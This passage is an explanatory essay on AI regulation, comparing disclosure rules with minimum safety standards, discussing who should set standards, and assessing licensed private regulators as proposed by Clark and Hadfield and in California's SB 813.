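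### Disclosure or a minimum standard

Most of the American rules require disclosure, which gives buyers more information about each developer and leaves the choice to them. A minimum standard is a level of safety that every developer must meet to stay on the market, so it also protects people who don't buy AI products.

Suppose two developers have the same number of customers. The first causes $100 million a year in expected harm to outsiders, and the second $20 million. If disclosure persuades a tenth of the first developer's customers to move to the second, and harm is proportional to the number of customers, total harm falls from $120 million to $112 million. A standard that makes the first developer reduce its harm to $40 million would cut the total to $60 million. It would also narrow the gap between them from $80 million to $20 million, so buyers would have less reason to compare them.

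Disclosure works better than this if the careless developer improves to keep its customers, as restaurants in Los Angeles seem to have done. But diners had their own health to protect, whereas a customer of the first developer bears almost none of the $100 million. Disclosure also suits matters of taste, such as how strictly a chatbot should filter violent fiction. A regulator has no good reason to decide these as long as users know what they are getting.

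A government can enforce a minimum standard and also publish grades that let buyers compare. Los Angeles could punish restaurants that scored below 60 and let diners choose among the rest by their grades. For AI, a government could set a minimum standard for security against model theft and publish how far each developer exceeds it. If it didn't publish this, a developer that met the minimum would gain little from doing better. California considered a similar arrangement. An earlier draft of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called for both a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but the final law includes neither.

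### Who sets the standard

The economist Hayne Leland made the classic case for minimum standards in 1979. Akerlof's used cars illustrate it. If a law removes the lemons, buyers will pay up to $10,000 for any car on the market. Owners of good cars, who want at least $8,000, then return, and each sale creates $2,000 in value. But the law also prevents lemon sales. If owners would have accepted $3,000 for a lemon worth $4,000 to buyers, each of those sales would have created $1,000 in value. With equal numbers of good cars and lemons, the gain is twice the loss.

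Leland found that standards do the most good where buyers care a lot about quality, where good quality costs little more to produce, and where few people want a cheap, inferior version. Harm to third parties, which his model leaves out, strengthens the case for standards.

Leland also warned against letting an industry set its own standard. Established sellers tend to set it too high, because they can charge more when fewer competitors can meet it. He had professions such as medicine in mind, but leading AI developers also have a large say in the rules they must follow. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

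In AI the bias could go either way. A large developer may favour paperwork that it can afford and a start-up can't, while resisting a rule that would delay its own next model, even if the delay would protect the public. The $500 million revenue threshold in the Illinois text reduces the first danger by exempting small companies from the audits, but it also means that a small company could train a very dangerous model without being audited.

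### Licensed private regulators

Governments may not know enough about AI to set good standards or check them. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the cooperation paper with Askell, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper and more effective methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let standards fall.

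SB 813 began as a version of this idea. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed this presumption before the bill passed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

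The main objection is that developers would hire whichever regulator asked least of them, as the plants in Gujarat hired auditors who reported what the plants wanted. The legal protection in the first version of SB 813 would have made a lenient certificate even more valuable. Clark and Hadfield relied on the government to prevent this by monitoring the results. That could work for frequent accidents, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have more of them. But even a lax regulator would probably go decades without a rare catastrophe among its clients, so monitoring results would not work for those.

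The government could instead assign regulators to developers by lottery and have its own experts repeat some of their tests. The Gujarat trial suggests that this would make the regulators more honest. But they could no longer win clients with better or cheaper methods, and competition over methods was the main reason for creating the market. The government could restore some of the incentive to improve methods by giving more work to regulators whose findings its experts confirm, as long as those experts are good enough to judge the findings.
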